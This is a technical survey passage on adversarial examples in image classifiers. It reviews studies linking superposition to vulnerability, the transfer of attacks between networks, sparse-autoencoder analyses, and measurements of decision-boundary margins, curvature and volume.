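Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which one can compute the correct label of any input, including a perturbed one. Each input consists of $k$ blocks of numbers between 0 and 1, one block per class, with most of the numbers zero. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ hidden features, $h = W_e x$, and computes the logits from them, $z = W_d h$. Even networks with $m < k$ classified more than 95% of inputs correctly.

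An attack on this task succeeds only if it changes the network's prediction without changing the correct class. Researchers can check here whether the correct class has changed, whereas with photographs they usually have to assume that a small perturbation doesn't change it.

For example, a network might have four classes, with one input number for each, and two hidden dimensions. The class vectors point right, up, left and down, and the network uses them both to map the input into the hidden layer and to compute the logits from it. The logits of the first two classes are then $x_1 - x_3$ and $x_2 - x_4$. The network correctly assigns the input $(0.6, 0.5, 0, 0)$ to class 1, since 0.6 is greater than 0.5.

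Proposition 1 in the paper is the formula $J^\top n$ from the previous section, with $J = W_e$. The best $\ell_2$ perturbation for moving an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

In the example, this gives $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$ for an attack from class 1 to class 2. The fourth number is already zero and can't go lower, but changing each of the other three by 0.04 gives $(0.56, 0.54, 0.04, 0)$. Class 1 still has the largest total, but the logits for classes 1 and 2 are now 0.52 and 0.54, so the network predicts class 2. A third of the change in the logit gap came from the input for class 3, which is neither the correct class nor the predicted one.

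So anyone who knows the class vectors can predict the sign and relative size of every entry in the perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues compared these predictions with successful $\ell_2$ PGD attacks at a budget of 0.2. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave 0.00. Adding biases and a ReLU to the decoder did not change the figures for the two larger sizes.

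This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the PGD gradient is exactly $W_e^\top$ times a mixture of boundary normals. PGD therefore follows the predicted direction whenever one wrong class dominates the mixture, even if all the class vectors are orthogonal. A high cosine similarity confirms that PGD behaves as the algebra predicts, but it doesn't show that superposition made the network vulnerable. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because any perturbation that closes the gap between two logits must have a positive component along the predicted direction.

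Attacks that don't use the network's gradient are a slightly harder test. For 90 classes and a budget of 0.1, PGD's cosine similarity with the predicted direction was 0.97. The similarity was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing outputs at nearby inputs, and 0.55 for Square Attack, which searches using only the network's scores. Square Attack found part of the predicted direction without following a gradient, though it also needed a similarity above zero to succeed.

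The evidence that compression causes the vulnerability comes from varying the number of dimensions. When $m$ equalled $k$, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. With that many dimensions, the network can give each class its own dimension and make the logits proportional to the true totals, so that its prediction changes only when the correct answer does.

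They also measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 while varying the number of classes per dimension.

| Classes per dimension ($k/m$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with $m = 2$ | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy with $m = 5$ | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension seem to conflict with the absence of successful attacks. This may be because robust accuracy also counts inputs that the network misclassified before the attack and inputs whose correct class the attack changed.

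Along each row, the number of classes rises with the compression, so having more classes to confuse might partly explain the decline. But comparing the two rows suggests that compression matters much more. Robust accuracy was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions and 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions.

Overlap alone doesn't make such a network vulnerable, though. Suppose three class vectors lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. There are more classes than dimensions and every pair overlaps, but each logit equals 1.5 times the class's own total minus half the sum of all three totals. The logits are therefore always in the same order as the totals, and the network is never wrong. In general, a linear network needs $k - 1$ dimensions to classify every input correctly in this task. With fewer, it must get some inputs wrong, and PGD can find them near inputs that it gets right.

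The number of dimensions also doesn't determine what an attack looks like. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, in which class 1 points along $(1, 0)$ and class 2 along $(0, 1)$. If class 3 points halfway between them, along $(1, 1)$, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves class 3's input unchanged. If class 3 points along $(1, -1)$ instead, the attack changes its input more than either of the others. The recorded perturbation therefore distinguishes two networks with the same number of classes and dimensions. The researchers also trained a network with one class vector kept at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes didn't change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

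### Why attacks transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained separately. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could explain this if correlations in the training data determine how features are arranged, since features would then overlap in similar ways in networks trained on similar data.

Stevinson and colleagues worked out that the best perturbation for their linear networks depends only on the dot products among the encoder directions and class vectors. Rotating all these vectors together leaves the dot products unchanged, so two networks that differ only by such a rotation have the same best perturbation, even if their individual hidden units look completely different.

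To test this, they trained networks on three kinds of data, which differed in how the inputs were correlated. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, the classes were paired, and the inputs of paired classes were active together. In the third, the classes formed a circle, and the inputs of neighbouring classes tended to be active together. For each condition, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

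| Correlation in the data | Similarity of class-vector arrangement (six classes, two dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circular | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity of two networks here is the correlation between their tables of cosines between class vectors. Transfer rose steeply with similarity, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment changed the data along with the geometry, and correlated data might also make attacks transfer for other reasons. Comparing more and less similar pairs of networks within one condition would help separate the effect of geometry from other effects of the data.

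The proof also does not fully extend to deep networks, because it requires the encoders to match as well as the class vectors. In a deep network, the Jacobian plays the encoder's role. It varies from input to input and could differ between two networks whose class vectors have the same arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different random starts arranged their class vectors similarly, with a correlation of 0.99 between their cosine tables for CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions. They did not report how often attacks transferred between those classifiers.

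They found an exception in a vision transformer that had been pretrained on millions of other images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It classified nearly every image correctly, and its class vectors were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly from run to run. They think networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrive at the same order because the same pairs of classes are hard for all of them to separate. If so, nothing would determine the order in a network that separates every pair easily.

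### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, image networks that divide a picture into patches, with a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. For CIFAR-10, this bottleneck had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. They then measured how each attack affected classes other than its source and target. In one example, an attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

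They compared two lists of numbers for each successful attack from class $s$ to class $t$. One describes what the perturbation does to each class score, according to the gradient at the original image:

$$a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta.$$

The other depends only on the class vectors:

$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

They computed the correlation between the two lists over all classes except the source and target, because including those two would have inflated the result. For CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. The pattern was weaker for CIFAR-100, where it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

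The chain rule explains part of this. Since $\nabla_x z_c = J^\top w_c$, the first list is $a_c = w_c \cdot J\delta$, and $J\delta$ is approximately the feature displacement. Both lists are therefore dot products with the same class vectors, the first using the displacement and the second using the boundary normal. If the displacement is parallel to the normal, the correlation is 1, however the classes are arranged.

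The displacement also has little freedom to vary in two dimensions. Suppose ten class vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, and an attack moves an image from one class to its neighbour. To close the logit gap, the displacement must be within 90 degrees of the boundary normal. If it were equally likely to point in any direction within that range, the average correlation over the other eight classes would be about 0.69. The measured 0.89 is clearly higher, so the attack followed the normal more closely than a random direction in that range would, but much of the correlation comes from having only two dimensions.

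A low correlation is also expected at the other end. With ten dimensions, the class vectors can be nearly at right angles, which makes $r_c$ close to zero for every class except the source and target and leaves little variation for the perturbation to correlate with. So the correlation would probably fall from high to low even if the bottleneck had no effect on the network's vulnerability. The measurement does show that the gradients at the original image still describe the attack's side effects after 50 steps through a deep nonlinear network.

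Another concern is that representing ten classes in two dimensions reduced the vision transformer's accuracy on unperturbed images to 58.7%, compared with 89.3% in ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, which performed much better with the bottleneck.

| Bottleneck dimensions (CIFAR-10) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
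| Vision transformer: correlation | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Vision transformer: clean accuracy | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50: correlation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50: clean accuracy | 94.5% | 96.6% | 96.3% | 97.2% |

On CIFAR-100, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at about 83% for every bottleneck, but the correlation still fell from 0.38 to 0.15, so low accuracy doesn't explain the pattern.

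The bottleneck's width changed the structure of the perturbations but barely changed the attacks' success rate. In a separate test with a budget of 2/255, the vision transformer's robust accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Those figures are about 20% and 15% of the images it classified correctly before the attack, so the widest bottleneck was, if anything, slightly worse. Stevinson and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from reduced capacity. It also shows that giving each class its own dimension, which eliminated successful attacks in the linear task, barely protected an image classifier. Superposition among the class vectors can't be the main reason for that network's vulnerability, although superposition in earlier layers might be.

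Their last test used weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, instead of a bottleneck. Weight decay tends to make a network's features vary along fewer directions. As the researchers increased it from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the vision transformer's 384 features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

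These results suggest that ordinary regularisation may unintentionally create adversarial vulnerability. But the experiment measured the structure of attacks, and the bottleneck results show that this structure can change a lot while robust accuracy hardly changes. The number of directions along which features vary also doesn't fully explain the correlation. With weight decay of 0.6, the features varied along ten directions and the correlation was 0.40, but with an explicit ten-dimensional bottleneck it was only 0.16.

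### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

If superposition causes vulnerability, increasing it should make a network easier to attack. It's less obvious that making a network robust should reduce superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested both effects in networks like those of Elhage and colleagues.

Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions and reconstruct them:

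$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The inputs are the features, so the entries of $W^\top W$ give every overlap between feature directions. Each feature that the network represents has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared entries of $W$ is roughly the number of features represented. Dividing this sum by the number of hidden dimensions gives the features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition.

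These networks have no classes and therefore no decision boundaries, so an attack tries to make the reconstruction as inaccurate as possible. Gorton and Lewis also used a single gradient step from a slightly noisy input instead of PGD, with a budget of 10% of the average input length. The toy results are evidence about interference, but they provide little evidence about the paths PGD takes.

Gorton and Lewis changed the amount of superposition by varying how often the features were present in the data, from always to 10% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. Elhage and colleagues had already found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, using attacks derived from the weights because gradients were often zero. When Gorton and Lewis repeated that experiment, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features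 per dimension.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because when fewer features are present, fewer ReLUs are active and an attack has fewer ways to affect the output.

To test the other direction, they adversarially trained the networks on an equal mixture of original and perturbed inputs. At a given sparsity, the resulting networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large without adversarial training. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, but they needed perturbations as large as 80% of the input's length to remove superposition completely.

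*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers an explanation for the reduction in superposition. Adversarially trained toy networks consistently represented fewer features, and the features they dropped had more interference on average than those they kept. The remaining features tended to form antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions along it.

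Antipodal pairs also appear in Gorton and Lewis's results, where vulnerability dipped temporarily at the level of superposition that produces them. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this dip, but it may well be partly because raising one feature in a pair can only lower the readout of the other, and the ReLU removes this effect whenever the other feature is absent. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are easier to attack than others, which is consistent with Stevinson and colleagues' example of two networks with equal dimensions but different attacks.

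### Looking for superposition in ResNet-18

In a real image network, nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers have to estimate them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$q = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, q,$$

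where $q$ has more entries than $h$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the dictionary, and the corresponding entry of $q$ says how strongly that direction is active. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert q \rVert_1,$$

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping most entries of $q$ at or near zero. Another version, called TopK, simply keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. If the method works, each entry of $q$ corresponds to one feature of the original network.

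Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the four main stages of ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, including a standard model and several robust models. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the robust models' activations more accurately than the standard model's. They take this as a sign of less superposition, because features that are numerous and overlap heavily should be harder for an autoencoder to separate. They could not manipulate superposition directly in these networks, so this experiment tests only whether robustness affects superposition.

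They also counted how many dictionary entries were active before and after an attack. If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features slightly. Each average covers 100,000 images. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack.

| Part of the network | Original images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
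| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, images attacked with PGD activated about 2.8 times as many entries as the original images, while the one-step attack changed the number by only 2%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an iterative attack can exploit interference in each layer and build on it in the next.

The count could also rise because the autoencoder learns its dictionary from ordinary activations and may need many entries to approximate an unfamiliar vector, even if the network itself doesn't use those features. Random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison, but Gorton and Lewis report only the two attacks. Stevinson and colleagues made a partial check on a different network, a vision transformer trained on images and text. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction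 and tested whether the labels changed. In three earlier layers, the network still classified 99% of the original images correctly and at most 2% of the attacked ones, so the reconstruction preserved the attack. In the last layer, the figures were 86% and 11%, so the reconstruction was less faithful.

More generally, the number of features depends on the autoencoder's settings. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that with a weak sparsity penalty, the number kept growing with dictionary size because the autoencoder split single features into several. With a stronger penalty, it levelled off. They recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not treating the counts as literal. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones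 on several standard evaluations, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the dictionary matches the network's own features.

Bereska and colleagues also reached a different conclusion about robustness. They calculated each dictionary entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}.$$

For example, $F$ is 100 if 100 entries are equally active, but close to 1 if one entry accounts for almost all the activation. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the values computed directly from the weights.

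They then used PGD to adversarially train many networks. For tasks with two classes, the effective number of features rose to as much as twice its original value. For tasks with ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many.

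This contradicts the simple prediction that robustness requires less superposition. The two studies used different measures, datasets and training budgets, and these differences, rather than the networks, may explain why their results disagree. For example, an autoencoder might reconstruct a robust model's activations well because they are more regular, but still use a wide range of dictionary entries. Until researchers can change superposition in a large network while holding everything else fixed, the toy experiments remain the best evidence that superposition causes vulnerability.

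### Adding pixels that carry no information

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, controlled the geometry of the input instead. They spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant value. In their main experiment, they placed the original pixels five positions apart, so these made up one in 25 pixels of the enlarged image. The constant pixels never changed during training, so the network did not learn how to respond to changes in them.

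They trained a ResNet-18 on the enlarged images and ran 20 steps of $\ell_\infty$ PGD with a budget of 8/255, allowing the attack to change every pixel. They then reset the added pixels to their constant value, kept the attack's changes to the original pixels, and classified the image again.

| Network | Unperturbed images | After PGD | After PGD and reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary images | 90.47% | 0.07% | – |
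| Trained on enlarged images | 95.63% | 0.00% | 88.11% |

The reset raised accuracy from zero to 88%, so the attack had relied almost entirely on the added pixels. The result was similar for every constant that Bai and colleagues tried. They conclude that the network's loss rises steeply when the added pixels change.

The success rate could not have shown this because PGD had already reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0.07%, leaving almost no room for a further fall. For the same reason, the figures don't establish Bai and colleagues' claim that enlarging the images made the network more vulnerable. A comparison at smaller budgets could test that claim.

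The experiment doesn't show that the network is robust to changes in the original pixels. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel can change by up to 8/255 regardless of the others, so the original pixels could still be carrying a full-sized perturbation after the reset. But PGD chose that perturbation to work together with the changes to the added pixels. Once those changes have pushed the image across a boundary, the gradient no longer indicates how to cross it using the original pixels alone.

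Bai and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. A similar attack with ten steps left accuracy at 60% after the reset, compared with 88% for the 20-step attack. The shorter attack took more of its steps near the original image, which may be why its changes to the original pixels lowered accuracy more on their own.

The recovery also depended on how the added pixels lined up with the network's first layer. That layer moves a small filter across the image in steps of a fixed size, called the stride. With a stride of 2, accuracy after the reset was 88.11% when the original pixels were five apart, 12.67% when they were four apart and 0.01% when they were two apart. With strides of 3 and 4, accuracy was again almost zero when the spacing equalled the stride.

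Bai and colleagues suggest that such alignment makes it harder for the network to learn that the added pixels are constant. There is also a simpler way to look at it. When the spacing equals the stride, the original pixels always fall under the same parts of the filter, and the added pixels contribute the same amount everywhere. On unperturbed images, the first layer then does what an ordinary layer would do with the original picture. (This may also explain some of the gain in clean accuracy. If the ordinary network had the same first layer, its filter skipped every other pixel position, whereas spacing the pixels two apart lets the filter visit all of them.)

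In these aligned networks, the perturbation left on the original pixels fooled the network on nearly every image. For the networks that recovered, the obvious next test is to run PGD on the original pixels alone, holding the added pixels constant throughout. Bai and colleagues' attack doesn't account for the reset, so their 88% is not an estimate of how the network would do in that test.

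## Measurements of the boundary around real images

In a network trained on photographs, the input-space boundary has no simple formula, so researchers use attacks to find points on it. They can use many such points to estimate how far the boundary is from an image, in how many directions it is close, how sharply it bends and how large its surface is. PGD doesn't search for the nearest boundary point, so several of these studies use a different method.

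### Searching in perpendicular directions

One attack on an image finds one route to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues wanted to know how many perpendicular routes there are and how quickly successive routes get longer. They searched with Ipopt, a general-purpose solver for constrained optimisation, instead of PGD.

1. Find a short perturbation $\delta_1$ that changes the label. Ipopt minimises $1/L(x+\delta) + \kappa\lVert\delta\rVert$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, subject to two constraints: the network must misclassify the image, and every pixel must stay in its valid range. A binary search sets $\kappa$.
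2. Search again, with the added constraint that the new perturbation is at right angles to $\delta_1$.
3. Continue, keeping each new perturbation at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
4. Check the directions in between. Draw 100 random mixtures of the perturbations and locate the boundary along each by binary search.

Two earlier studies, by Tramèr and colleagues in 2017 and He and colleagues in 2018, chose perpendicular directions and then clipped the pixels to their valid range, which changes a vector's direction. When Paiton and colleagues checked both procedures on 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors was still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

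The main experiment covered 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. There were two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, with a standard and a robust version of each. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a first, fifth or tenth perturbation within a given $\ell_2$ distance. (Paiton and colleagues report accuracies, which appear to be the share of images not yet misclassified, multiplied by the network's accuracy on unperturbed images.)

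| $\ell_2$ distance | Standard: 1st | 5th | 10th | Robust: 1st | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 85 | 81 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther from the images. In both networks, the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one perpendicular direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. In the standard network, the median first perturbation was slightly longer than 0.1 and the median tenth was shorter than 0.25.

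Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular perturbations for every CIFAR-10 image, more than a network that was linear around each image would allow. With two classes and a flat boundary, the shortest perturbation runs along the normal, so every direction perpendicular to that perturbation is parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes there are nine boundaries around the predicted class, so an exact search would find at most nine such perturbations if pixel limits are ignored.

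The extra directions are more likely to come from a boundary that bends around the image than from a poor search. A poor search could produce them even on a flat boundary, since ten perpendicular directions that lean equally towards it would each cross it at $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the margin. But the first perturbation would then be much longer than necessary, and Paiton and colleagues' first distances agree with margins that others have measured.

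The random mixtures usually reached the boundary at about the same distance as the perturbations they combined. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away in directions between two perturbations than along either one. These distances varied less for the robust network.

These distances are all upper bounds. The search greedily takes the shortest perturbation it can find at each step, and a different first choice might leave shorter ones for later. But the distances for the mixtures may also be underestimated, because Paiton and colleagues left out mixtures for which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, and long perturbations are more likely to leave that range. They excluded up to 60% of the mixtures in the standard network and 40% in the robust one.

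The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already at or near the limit. In six-dimensional subspaces around MNIST digits, about 90% of mixtures for the standard network reached the boundary only outside the range, and the search found fewer than 30 perpendicular perturbations for over 95% of the digits.

The sample is also small. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and each CIFAR-10 network came from a single training run. On MNIST, where Paiton and colleagues trained each type of network five times, the results varied less between runs than between images.

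### How much the boundary bends

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues needed second derivatives, so they trained networks with ELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLUs.

Let $F = z_i - z_j$ be the difference between two logits and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. At a boundary point, the curvature along a unit vector $t$ that lies in the boundary is, apart from its sign,

$$\frac{t^\top H\, t}{\lVert \nabla_x F \rVert_2}.$$

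In the toy network with the circular boundary, $F = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$. Both second derivatives are 2 and the gradient has length 2 on the circle, so the curvature is 1, which is one divided by the radius.

For CIFAR-10 the boundary has 3,071 dimensions. At each crossing, Paiton and colleagues computed its principal curvatures, which are the curvatures along a set of 3,071 perpendicular directions that includes those in which the boundary bends most sharply. They also measured the curvature within smaller subspaces, such as the span of the first ten perturbations. This part of the study covered 50 images for ResNet-50 and only ten for the larger network, because the second derivatives take a lot of computation.

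Every boundary crossing had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more within the subspaces of short perturbations than within random subspaces. Its mean curvature was higher between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, and the difference was smaller in random subspaces.

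Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, and tested two of them on spheres, where every principal curvature equals one divided by the radius. However, each error they reported for the formula that Poole and colleagues published in 2016 is exactly what one extra zero among the $n$ computed values would produce, which hardly matters in thousands of dimensions. The formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis did much worse, with an average error of about 150,000 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the true curvature is 0.1.

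### Which classes lie nearby

The 50 perturbations around an image can lead to different wrong classes. Paiton and colleagues measured this variety with entropy, which is zero if every perturbation leads to the same class and highest if the nine wrong classes are equally common.

In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. The largest increase was for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98. The entropy fell for birds, from 1.72 to 1.59, and for ships, from 1.74 to 1.39. The paper concludes that adversarial training makes the classes around an image more evenly mixed.

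The result was weaker in the larger network, where entropy rose for only six classes. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in WideResNet-70-16. With ten images per class, such differences may be mostly noise. The longer perturbations needed to fool a robust network could also reach more classes because they go farther. Comparing the two networks at equal distances would test this.

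### Margins within chosen subspaces

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose sets of directions in advance and measured the margin within each set. They used DeepFool with every step restricted to a given subspace, and ignored the pixel limits because they wanted to measure distances to the boundary rather than produce plausible images.

For real images, each subspace contained wave patterns from a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The patterns came from the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves ranging from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine textures (high frequencies). On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were more even across frequencies.

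The pattern of margins could reflect the architecture rather than the data. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks. For MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern also reversed, though not exactly. The architecture had stayed the same, so the position of the boundary must depend on where the data hold information about the classes.

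A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed had large margins at high frequencies. So did an ordinary CIFAR-10 network after a few more epochs of training on the filtered images. The network trained only on filtered images lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the originals. A network trained on the originals classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, because it had boundaries along the high frequencies and removing those frequencies moved many images across them.

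Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that help distinguish the training classes. Another of their experiments shows that networks don't create boundaries along every such direction. They built 100-dimensional data with two informative directions. Along $u_1$, the classes were at $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, so a single flat boundary could separate them. Along $u_2$, they alternated in bands 10 units apart.

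When $\epsilon$ was below 0.2, the network learned the bands and almost ignored $u_1$. When $\epsilon$ was above 0.5, it used only $u_1$, which allows a margin of only $\epsilon$, even though the bands allow a margin of about 5. Test accuracy was 100% throughout. Training can favour a simple way of separating the classes over one with a larger margin, which may be one reason why boundaries lie so close to images.

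The same sensitivity to small shifts in the data appears in adversarial training. In CIFAR-10 networks trained with $\ell_2$ PGD, margins grew most at high frequencies, although the training perturbations had almost no high-frequency content. The shifts along low frequencies apparently caused the networks to stop using high-frequency features. The effect can also be local. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 training images with adversarial versions and trained an existing ResNet-18 a little further. The boundary moved much farther away from those 100 images along the original attack direction, but it moved much less around 1,000 unchanged images.

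### Attacks in random subspaces

Random subspaces hide these differences because a random subspace nearly always has a small component along any given direction. In the earlier synthetic data with one informative direction, the median margin was 102 in a three-dimensional subspace that excluded that direction, but 27.9 in a random one.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured this effect with ordinary PGD in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* For each image, they let the attack change only a random subset of the pixel values. They tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with perturbation budgets defined in several norms. They adjusted the step size because some standard choices left the perturbation well inside the budget.

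With $d$ of the $n$ pixel values available and an $\ell_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the success rate depended almost entirely on one number:

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

For example, an attack that can change only 1% of the values needs 100 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget or 10 times the $\ell_2$ budget to succeed equally often. The rule was somewhat less accurate for $\ell_1$ budgets.

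A linear classifier gives the same formula. Its margin is the logit gap divided by the $q$-norm of the gradient. Choosing $d$ of the $n$ coordinates at random keeps, on average, a fraction $d/n$ of the sum $\sum_i |w_i|^q$, so the norm shrinks to about $(d/n)^{1/q}$ of its original value. Godfrey and colleagues take this match as support for the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in many dimensions.

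This is consistent with the bending that Paiton and colleagues found, since they measured little curvature in random subspaces and more in the subspaces where the boundary is closest. A random-subspace attack mostly measures how much of the gradient lies in the subspace, and could easily miss bending in a few directions.

Dohmatob and colleagues work out when perturbations confined to a small subspace are enough to change labels. This depends on $\alpha$, the length of the unit boundary normal's projection onto the subspace. For a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions and a flat boundary passes through their centre. Perturbations of length at most 10 within a random 100-dimensional subspace can then change about 68% of the labels, although a typical input has length 100.

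An attack restricted to a chosen subspace can do much better than one in a random subspace if the boundary normals at different images point in similar directions. Dohmatob and colleagues build such a subspace from the directions along which the normalised gradients vary most. If an attack within it succeeds with small perturbations, this shows that many images share directions in which the boundary is close. Success in a random subspace doesn't show this, since even one flat boundary with an arbitrary normal would allow it.

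Raising an image's resolution adds dimensions, and whether this brings the boundary closer depends on how one measures distance. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that on one dataset, the average squared change per pixel needed for an untargeted attack fell from 0.00067 to 0.000043 as image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the Euclidean length of the perturbation rose by about 60%.

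### The volume of the boundary

Margins describe the nearest part of the boundary but not the boundary's size. Burfitt and colleagues estimate its volume, the higher-dimensional equivalent of surface area. Computing this directly is impractical, so they use a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. The region within a small distance $r$ of a smooth surface has a volume of about $2r$ times the surface's own volume. The remaining terms depend on curvature and higher powers of $r$.

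Researchers drew 100,000 random points from a chosen region and ran the one-step fast gradient sign method on each, with a budget of $r$. The share of points whose label changes estimates how much of the region lies within $r$ of the boundary. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is a lower bound, because the attack can miss a nearby boundary. The budgets ranged from 0.0003 to 0.003, small enough that a single linear step should be fairly accurate.

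Burfitt and colleagues sampled the whole space of valid inputs, boxes around training images, and boxes around boundary points found on straight lines between images of different classes. They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, which randomly disables units during training to reduce overfitting. They left the whole-space volumes out of the dropout results because measurement noise made them less informative.

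In convolutional networks, the volume around training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that smaller, simpler boundaries are associated with better performance. But the volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. The results were less consistent in fully connected networks. On MNIST, the volume between classes fell with dropout under one training algorithm and rose under another.

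The boxes around training images contain mostly noisy images. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each pixel could differ from the original by up to 0.05, so a typical image in the box is at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.6 from the original. The nearest boundary of Paiton and colleagues' standard network was only around 0.1 away. The volume therefore measures the boundary around noisy versions of the photographs, and might not change in the same way as the margins of the original photographs.

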